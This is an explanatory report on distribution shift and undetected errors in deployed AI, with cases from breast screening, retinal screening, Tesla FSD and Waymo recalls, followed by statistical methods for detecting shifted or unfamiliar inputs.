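A developer who reported only the AUROC would say that the model works equally well on all three scanners. Pooling the images would not help much either, because the AUROC would still be 0.97 if half came from the original scanner and half from the one with higher scores.

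Staff would soon notice the extra recalls in the second row. Anyone who tracks the recall rate would also see that it is low in the third row, but the 22 additional missed cancers would go undetected until the women developed symptoms or attended their next screening.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a breast-cancer model for their study and set its threshold on images from Hologic scanners so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. When they applied the model to images from three other manufacturers, AUROC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer equal.

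The worst case was a scanner made by IMS Giotto, where Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. The index is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A correction that used no diagnoses raised the scanner's index to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, the index was about 0.6 both before and after correction, because before correction a loss in sensitivity or specificity was offset by a similar gain in the other. The IMS Giotto images came from Hungary and the Hologic images from Britain, so differences between the patients may have contributed.

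The correction takes each score from the new scanner, finds its rank among recent scores from that scanner, and replaces it with the score that had the same rank on the original scanner. Images from about 250 women were enough to fit it. The method assumes that cancer is equally common in both groups. If the new clinic had more cancer, the correction would wrongly lower the scores. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot help if the new scanner makes cancers harder to distinguish.

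Real updates have had the same effect as the new scanner and software update that Roschewitz and colleagues simulated. In a retrospective test in north-east Scotland, a commercial breast-screening product with an AUROC of 0.95 would have recalled 47.7% of 55,916 women at the manufacturer's preset threshold. The screening service had recalled 5.0%. With a new threshold fitted to the site, the product's monthly recall rate would have been between 8% and 13% before the mammography machines received a software upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The product had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate stayed in its usual range.

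Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, observed this problem when they ran Google's breast-screening system at 12 sites of two London screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. The system read 9,266 women's mammograms soon after they were taken, but its answers did not affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, they saw that the system was flagging far too many women for recall and raised the threshold.

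| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective test. Newer scanners were probably part of the reason the system recalled so many women. In the retrospective images, it recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those from an older one. The human readers had also become more selective, and the share of women with cancer varied during the study. Even after the adjustment, the system recalled about twice as many women as the human reader at the second service.

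New equipment does not always degrade results. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated a breast screening service in which a model replaced one of two human readers. For every scanner manufacturer and site, the results were about as good as those of two human readers, or better. At a site with IMS Giotto scanners, the recall rate fell from 9.2% to 7.8% and sensitivity from 88.8% to 87.5%. A human still read every mammogram, which limits the harm a badly set threshold can do.

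### The eye-screening system that rejected its images

A system can avoid some silent errors by refusing to answer, but refusing has drawbacks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system checked the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Its developers designed it to reject poor-quality photographs instead of guessing.

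In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the pictures, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images came out dim or blurred. This was covariate shift, and some photographs may have lacked the detail needed for any diagnosis.

When the system rejected a photograph, nurses knew at once that something was wrong, but the original procedure still referred the patient to an eye specialist, which could mean a trip to another hospital and a day off work. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, and some were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that looked healthy to them. The system processed images remotely, so slow internet connections caused further delays. The team later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected photographs before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

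A looser quality check would have spared many patients a referral, but the system would then have made predictions on photographs unlike those it was trained on. The study did not measure how many of those predictions would have been wrong, so it does not show whether the strict check prevented enough errors to justify the extra referrals.

### How much harm to patients is on record?

None of these studies reports a patient harmed by a silent error, or a measured decline in a product's performance while doctors were relying on its answers. The London study comes closest because it used live images, but human readers made every decision.

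Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, one of the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues criticised, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Researchers caught some failures before they could affect anyone. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that assessed blocked kidneys in young children. Before using it in care, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors its answers, and its performance dropped sharply. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of them had a blockage on the right side. Their images also looked different after the same processing. Adding age and side to the model helped only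 slightly, so those two differences probably did not explain most of the drop.

The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that little has occurred, because few people are in a position to record it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 commercial radiology products, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence.

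Even a hospital that looks for silent errors may wait years to find them. Kelly and colleagues followed women for up to 39 months in their retrospective test to learn which had a cancer that screening had missed. When such a cancer appears, the hospital would still have to determine whether a change in the images caused the model to miss it, since models and radiologists also miss cancers on familiar scanners.

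## What silent errors has shift caused in driving?

The best-documented case in driving is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

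In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more technical stage of investigation. By then the case included nine crashes, still with one death, and the number of vehicles covered had grown from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to react properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead describes a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which would be a silent error.

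### A warning that comes too late

When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see properly and alert the driver. It passes doubtful stretches of road to the driver, much as a confidence threshold in a hospital passes doubtful X-rays to a radiologist.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software again failed to detect the problem or didn't alert the driver in time. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

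A driving error is still silent in practice if the alert comes too late for the driver to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stationary truck. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers about 44 metres before braking and 60 metres during it. The alert must therefore come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the truck. A driver who has been relying on FSD may need longer. The definition of a silent error used for X-rays has no such deadline, because a radiologist can review a flagged image an hour later.

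A more sensitive detector would give earlier warnings but also more false ones. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has not linked either kind of change to a particular crash, but it writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD.

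The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Johna Story, 71, had left her vehicle to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare when a Tesla Model Y using FSD struck her at high speed. Tesla later settled with her family on undisclosed terms.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions.

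Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying every crash with FSD engaged, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. A rate would require the miles driven in glare, fog and dust, and a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions.

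### Tesla's position and the state of the case

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked how a camera-only system would cope with glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, answered that glare "does not blind the camera", according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that a picture taken into the sun looks washed out because of the processing that normally turns the sensor's raw light counts into an image, and that Tesla's software skips this step and uses the counts directly. He added that in fog the cars probably see slightly better than the average person.

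Tesla's instructions to owners are more cautious. The manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that direct sun, fog, rain and snow can significantly degrade performance. Tesla's manuals also require drivers to stay attentive at all times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, pointed this out in a message asking Tesla how the requirement fitted with its public statements. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Musk saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and asks Tesla whether that is accurate.

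Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter's 24 questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about the details of each crash. As of early December 2026, the analysis was still open and NHTSA had announced no recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the usual length of an engineering analysis at up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027. The agency then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

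### Unfamiliar images or missing information?

NHTSA's public documents do not establish why FSD missed the vehicles ahead. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked Tesla for the causes and the failure mechanism. Tesla replied that December, but in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) it asked the agency to keep parts of the response secret permanently, including Tesla's analysis of a crash.

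There are two main possibilities. The camera may have recorded a usable trace of the vehicle, but FSD failed to recognise it because it was trained on too few similar images. Or the images may not have contained enough information for any model to find the vehicle.

Fog can produce both problems on the same road because it reduces contrast exponentially with distance. In a hypothetical case, a dark car in clear air differs from its background by 90 steps on a camera's brightness scale of 0 to 255. In fog that leaves only 5% of the contrast at 100 metres, the difference at d metres is about 90 · exp(−3d/100).

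| Distance to the car | Difference from the background |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 43 steps |
| 50 m | 20 steps |
| 100 m | 4.5 steps |
| 150 m | 1.0 step |
| 200 m | 0.2 steps |

If random noise in the camera is about two steps, the car at 50 metres is pale but clearly visible. A model that misses it probably needs more training on fog. At 200 metres, the noise hides the car. Averaging over neighbouring pixels would help a little, but a distant car covers few pixels.

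Glare can remove information from an image. Suppose the sun pushes part of an image to maximum brightness, so that a truck and an empty road produce the same white patch, and a truck is present in 20% of such moments. If the rest of the image gives no clue, no model can do better than giving "truck" a probability of 0.20. More training images would not change that, but adding radar might, because it does not depend on the same light.

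More training could still fix the missing warning. A model trained mostly on clear roads might label the white patch "empty road" with a confidence of 0.99. After training on many such patches, it could learn to give that label a confidence of 0.80, and a threshold of 0.90 would then trigger an alert to the driver. The model would still miss the truck, but its error would no longer be silent. This matters for the Tesla case because the alleged defect is the missing warning. Even if only another sensor could have detected the vehicles ahead, better training data might have produced an earlier alert.

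Musk's account of glare suggests that the image processor can also lose information. If the sensor records a truck but the processor washes it out, the remedy is to feed the sensor's raw counts to the model, which requires neither a new sensor nor more processed images. This can't help where the sensor itself has reached its limit, and it can't restore contrast that fog removed before the light reached the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the change would have improved detection.

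On the same call, Musk treated snow more like a problem of unfamiliarity. He compared FSD to a good Californian driver in a Manhattan blizzard and suggested separate model settings for snowy regions.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked for evidence on both possibilities. It requested the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test two versions of the degradation detector. It also requested the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

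These answers alone would not settle the matter. Detection distance shrinks in fog whether the images are unfamiliar to the model or lack the information it needs, and finding few fog examples in the training data would not prove that more would have helped. A better test would be to retrain a model on similar scenes and run it on the recordings from before each crash. If it found the vehicle ahead, the recordings contained enough information to detect it. If neither the model nor people studying the recordings could find the vehicle, missing information would be the more likely cause.

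### Three Waymo recalls with different causes

A driving system can fail in an unusual scene for reasons unrelated to how it processes images. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued three recalls in 2025 and 2026 that are easy to mistake for cases of distribution shift.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so this was not a silent error of perception. Floods may have been rare in whatever data Waymo used to develop that response, but the recall report gives no cause and no evidence of shift. As a stopgap, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to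 flood.

Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes drove on before the bus had switched them off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the behaviour first appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, so the shift came from the software rather than the streets. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. An older feature made the cars avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and with the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a car as being in the way and moved it.

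The evidence therefore does not support a shift in the images as the explanation. The older feature's new inputs came from another part of Waymo's own software, though one could still call this a change in input distribution. The cars themselves gave no sign of the fault. Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, by monitoring its fleet, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A corrected version reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

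It is less clear whether shift caused the fault behind the construction-zone recall. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter a closed section of freeway and continue at speed. Shift could be the cause, since some arrangements of cones, signs and lane closures may differ from anything in the training data. Waymo also plans an update to detect when a car is in such a zone, which suggests that detection was part of the problem. But an outdated map or a bad planning rule could lead to the same behaviour, and NHTSA's letter does not give a cause. Waymo is restricting freeway driving until it has a remedy.

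### The death in Tempe in 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a much fuller account of an earlier death in its 2019 report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk.

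The car's sensors detected Herzberg despite the darkness. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was some 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, did so soon afterwards. The software then kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

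The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB did not trace the crash to a difference between training and road images. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may well have been rare in Uber's training data, and that could explain the changing labels. But the software's uncertainty was visible, because the label changed several times in a few seconds. A monitor could have treated those changes as a warning, but the system had no way to use them. Better images would not have corrected the discarded history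 or the one-second delay.

### Tests at night and in fog, rain and snow

Crash investigations rarely isolate the effect of the images, but researchers can do so by testing the same model on labelled photographs taken in good and bad conditions. Most of these tests use semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or person. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, researchers divide the number of pixels the model labels correctly by the number that either the model or the true labels assign to that class, then average the results over all classes. If a model labels 100 pixels as "person", 100 pixels truly show a person, and 60 are in both groups, the score for that class is 60/140, or 43%.

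In 2021 Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 street photographs divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. They tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of daytime street scenes in fair weather, mostly from German cities. One of them, HRNet, scores around 80% on Cityscapes, but it scored about 35% on ACDC and about 21% on the night images. When they trained the same network on ACDC's training images, it scored about 75% overall and 65% at night.

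Retraining recovered most of the loss, as it did with the distorted photographs in *LAION-C*, so missing information can explain at most the rest. Retraining also made the network familiar with ACDC's camera and with Swiss roads, so adapting to weather and darkness does not account for the whole gain.

The result cannot be applied to the Tesla crashes. ACDC has no separate category for glare or dust, and much of it falls outside NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility, which excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can handle them. HRNet is also an old network, and later models have done far better on ACDC, including some that were never trained on its images.

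*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested standard object detectors on photographs, including Cityscapes street scenes, with artificial noise, blur and weather added. The detectors' performance also dropped, to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Artificial fog is easier to control than real fog, but it does not reproduce all of real fog's effects on a camera.

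*MUSES*, a 2024 benchmark by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, pairs 2,500 street images with recordings from lidar, radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The images cover day and night in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. People labelled each scene first from the camera image alone, then again with help from the other sensors and a clear-weather picture of the same place. Differences between the two rounds show which parts of the scene a person could not make out from the camera image.

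MUSES scores models by panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding each object and outlining it correctly. A network that used only the camera scored about 47, and one that used every sensor scored about 54. In 2025 several of the same researchers reached 59.7 with CAFuser, a model that uses every sensor and adjusts how it combines them to suit the conditions. Extra sensors improve results in clear weather too, so not all of the gain comes from recovering information lost to darkness or fog. Part of CAFuser's further gain comes from its better design.

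Models' confidence estimates have improved less than their accuracy. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained on Cityscapes on images from ACDC and of streets in India. The newer models lost much less accuracy on these unfamiliar images than the older ones did, but they were not more reliable overall at estimating their own uncertainty. A car maker that switched to one of them could expect fewer errors in fog, but not necessarily better warning of the errors that remained.

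## How can a monitor tell that the images have shifted?

A monitor can compare a batch of recent images with a batch from the original source, which researchers call shift detection. It can also check each image individually as it arrives, which they call out-of-distribution detection. A hospital can often collect a few hundred X-rays before deciding whether the images have shifted. Tesla's visibility monitor has to assess what the cameras are recording now, because a car cannot wait for hundreds of foggy scenes.

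A batch can shift without containing any unusual images, so checking images one at a time can fail to reveal the shift. If a clinic that used to treat equal numbers of men and women starts to treat mostly women, each new image is still of a kind the clinic saw before. Comparing batches, however, will not detect one photograph of a shoe among 10,000 X-rays. Neither method uses correct labels, so neither can detect a change in the labels alone, as when two hospitals grade the same scan differently.

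### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test assumes that both batches come from the same distribution and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. At the 5% level, the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, so about 5% of comparisons raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. These tests work poorly on tens of thousands of pixel values, so the monitor usually first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as its features or softmax probabilities.

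The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per image, for example the probability that a model gives to "pneumonia". Let F_old(z) be the share of reference images for which this number is at most z, and F_new(z) the same share among the new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 70% of the reference X-rays but only 55% of the new ones get a pneumonia probability of 0.3 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other probability cutoff. Then D is 0.15. With n reference images and m new ones, D must exceed about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)) to raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 200 images in each set, the threshold is 0.136, so this gap raises an alarm. With 100 in each set, the threshold is 0.192, so the same gap is too small to raise one.

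A model with ten classes gives ten probabilities per image, and testing each one separately makes a false alarm more likely. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each test must reach the 0.5% level. With 200 images on each side, that requires a gap of 0.173.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole lists of features at once. It needs a similarity function k, often k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the features of two images and σ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

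MMD² = (average k within the old batch) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 · (average k between the batches)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a batch of old images with a batch of new ones. MMD² is the average similarity within the old batch plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between them. If nothing has changed, new images are on average as similar to old images as to each other, so MMD² is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.58 within the batches but 0.45 between them, MMD² is 0.28. To check whether chance could explain this value, the monitor pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as high. MMD can detect some changes that separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature miss. For example, two features that used to rise together may start to move in opposite directions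 while each keeps the same distribution.

Another option is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the old and new images differ.

### Which comparison detects the most?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They applied ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class, and varied the strength of each shift and how many images it affected. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected.

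| What the monitor compares | Test | 200 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network | MMD | 45% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 32% | 55% | not run |
| Old against new images | Second classifier | 28% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used only the classifier's softmax outputs, so a hospital could add it to an existing model without training anything. Its detection rate depended heavily on the strength of the shift and the share of images affected. With 200 images, it detected strong noise 67% of the time and slight noise 7% of the time. Using 10,000 images raised the rate for slight noise to only 10%. With 200 images, it detected shifts 28% of the time when they affected a tenth of the images and 70% of the time when they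 affected all of them.

The tests also detected a difference between the digits' standard training and test sets, which users had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged this shift harmless, so a detected shift does not by itself mean that the model is making more errors.

A second classifier can do better when more images are available. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 photographs of the retina to simulate changes in the mix of patients, where no single image is unusual. Such changes can matter, because the sensitivity of the paper's model to diabetic eye disease varied from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from only 261 photographs. With 500 training and 500 test images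 from each source, the second classifier always detected a shift towards lower image quality or towards patients with other illnesses. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the share of men and women 79% of the time. The other methods never detected that change reliably.

### Large batches and daily tests

The threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test shrinks as the batches grow. At the 5% level, it is 0.136 with 200 images in each batch and 0.014 with 20,000. Suppose the share of X-rays with a pneumonia probability below 0.3 falls from 80% to 78%. A small clinic with 200 images per batch would almost never detect the change, while a service with 20,000 would get an alarm about 95% of the time. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but the alarm would return with nearly every batch.

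Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, explain that no two real sources are exactly the same, so a test that assumes "no difference" will eventually reject that assumption if the samples keep growing. One remedy is to raise an alarm only when there is good evidence that the difference exceeds a chosen margin.

Small batches have the opposite problem. With 200 images on each side, a test will often miss a true gap of 0.10, so a negative result is not evidence that nothing has changed. Liu and Gandy's tests therefore assume that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and reject this only if the data show that the batches are closer than that. The margin is hard to choose because an MMD of 0.05, for example, does not correspond to any particular number of wrong diagnoses.

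Repeating the test adds false alarms. A monitor that runs one test a day at the 5% level will average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, with a 79% chance of at least one. Dividing the level by 30 brings that chance below 5%, but raises the threshold for comparing two sets of 200 images from 0.136 to 0.188.

A fixed alarm threshold is unreliable if it ignores batch size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, which are tables of numbers and categories rather than images. One of the methods tested was the population stability index, which compares histograms and usually has a fixed threshold of 0.2 in industry. With no shift, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. MMD with default settings rarely raised a false alarm, but it also detected almost none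 of the real shifts, which changed only the ages in the records.

### Which kind of shift is it?

In the earlier example, the hospital's share of "disease" answers rises from 10% to 25%, which could be due to more illness or a new scanner. In *Automatic dataset shift identification*, Roschewitz and colleagues try to tell these causes apart without labels for the new images. Their procedure uses the model's outputs together with features from a separate network trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels.

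1. Compare the new images with labelled reference images, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs and MMD on the features. If nothing differs, stop.
2. Estimate from the outputs how common the disease is among the new images.
3. Resample the reference images so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, report prevalence shift (label shift).
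5. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, so compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both kinds of shift. Otherwise report covariate shift alone.

In the hospital example, step 3 would produce a reference set in which 25% of patients have the disease. If the new X-rays look like that set, more patients are probably ill. If they still look different, the scanner is a more likely cause.

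Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, in batches of 500 images, or 250 exams for mammography. It correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts. When the disease rate and the mix of men and women changed together, it recognised the combination 75% of the time.

The procedure needs both outputs and features because each detects some shifts better than the other. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the features revealed every change of scanner or patient sex but only 65% of the changes in prevalence, which the outputs detected better. The separate network also detected subtle covariate shifts better than networks trained to sort images into labelled classes. This is consistent with the tendency of classifiers to discard information that doesn't help separate their classes. A batch of the blue melanomas described earlier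 would appear in the classifier's outputs as extra benign lesions, but a network that had kept information about colour could reveal the difference.

A monitor that tracks a model's features can also raise an alarm over changes that don't affect the model's outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways for two models. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of the outputs did so in 52%. When they changed the features only in directions that the last layer ignores, every output stayed the same, but the feature monitor still raised an alarm each time.

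Step 2 of the identification method estimates disease frequency by assuming that diseased images look the same as before, which is false if the scanner has changed. A scanner that makes the model predict "disease" more often could therefore lead to a false report of rising prevalence. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it cannot identify concept shift. All the test cases were made by resampling existing collections, so the method's accuracy on shifts that occur naturally in a hospital is unknown.

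### Scoring a single image

A monitor checking a single image has no batch to compare, so it needs a score and a threshold. A common threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and flags any image that scores beyond it.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so other scores use the logits directly, such as the largest logit or the energy score, log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k. Logits of 102 and 100 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 2 and 0, but their energy scores are 102.1 and 2.1. If familiar images usually have large logits, the score of 2.1 suggests an unfamiliar image even though the confidence is the same. A monitor can also use these scores to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, which is a separate task from detecting shift.

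A second family of scores measures distance in feature space. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance. Write e(x) for the features of image x, μ_c for the average features of class c in training, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

so an image far from every class gets a low score. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to the normal spread. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, and that they are uncorrelated. An image 5 units from the class average has a squared distance of 25 if it differs in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it differs in the second.

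### Do these scores answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that confidence and distance scores do not measure whether an image came from a different distribution. A confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which familiar label to choose, and a distance score measures whether the image's features are unusual. A classifier may also have discarded the information needed to detect the shift. Distance scores failed for this reason on dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats. Confidence scores can fail too, since a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks gave dogs the same range of confidence as trucks.

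Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features can separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best. Using features from four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both groups. A real monitor would not have examples of the unfamiliar images. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. With features from a far larger model, pretrained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect on photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

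They go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any method based on those features. The oracle was limited to a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might have separated more of the images. The shortfall does show that some of the difficulty comes from the features rather than the choice of score.

The oracle also did better than the Mahalanobis score on the same features, because it had learned which features mattered. Features that don't matter can hide a difference in one that does. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar image differs from the class average by 4 units in one of them. Distance in that feature alone separates such images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Over all 1,000 features, the squared distance of a familiar image averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the 4-unit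 difference adds only 16, so the AUROC falls to 0.60.

When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to select the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot select them in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive.

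A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs also wrongly accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images, on average across 14 models and three collections of such images. The table shows two of the models.

| Model | Score | Objects outside the 1,000 classes, accepted | Textures, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 77% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Largest logit | 80% | 54% |
| ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) | Softmax | 56% | 48% |
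| ViT-G/14 (DINOv2) | Largest logit | 45% | 34% |

### The case for using them anyway

A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing, as long as most unfamiliar images happen to produce unusual outputs or features. This is the best defence of these methods, and some evidence supports it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained document classifiers with one type of document left out, then measured how well the Mahalanobis score detected that type. For four types, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.94.

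Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a detector look far worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, which is worse than guessing. The model had trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. But correcting the test did not remove the problem that Li and colleagues describe. In a similar experiment on text, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on one newsgroup left out of training, while a classifier with labelled examples of that newsgroup reached 0.88.

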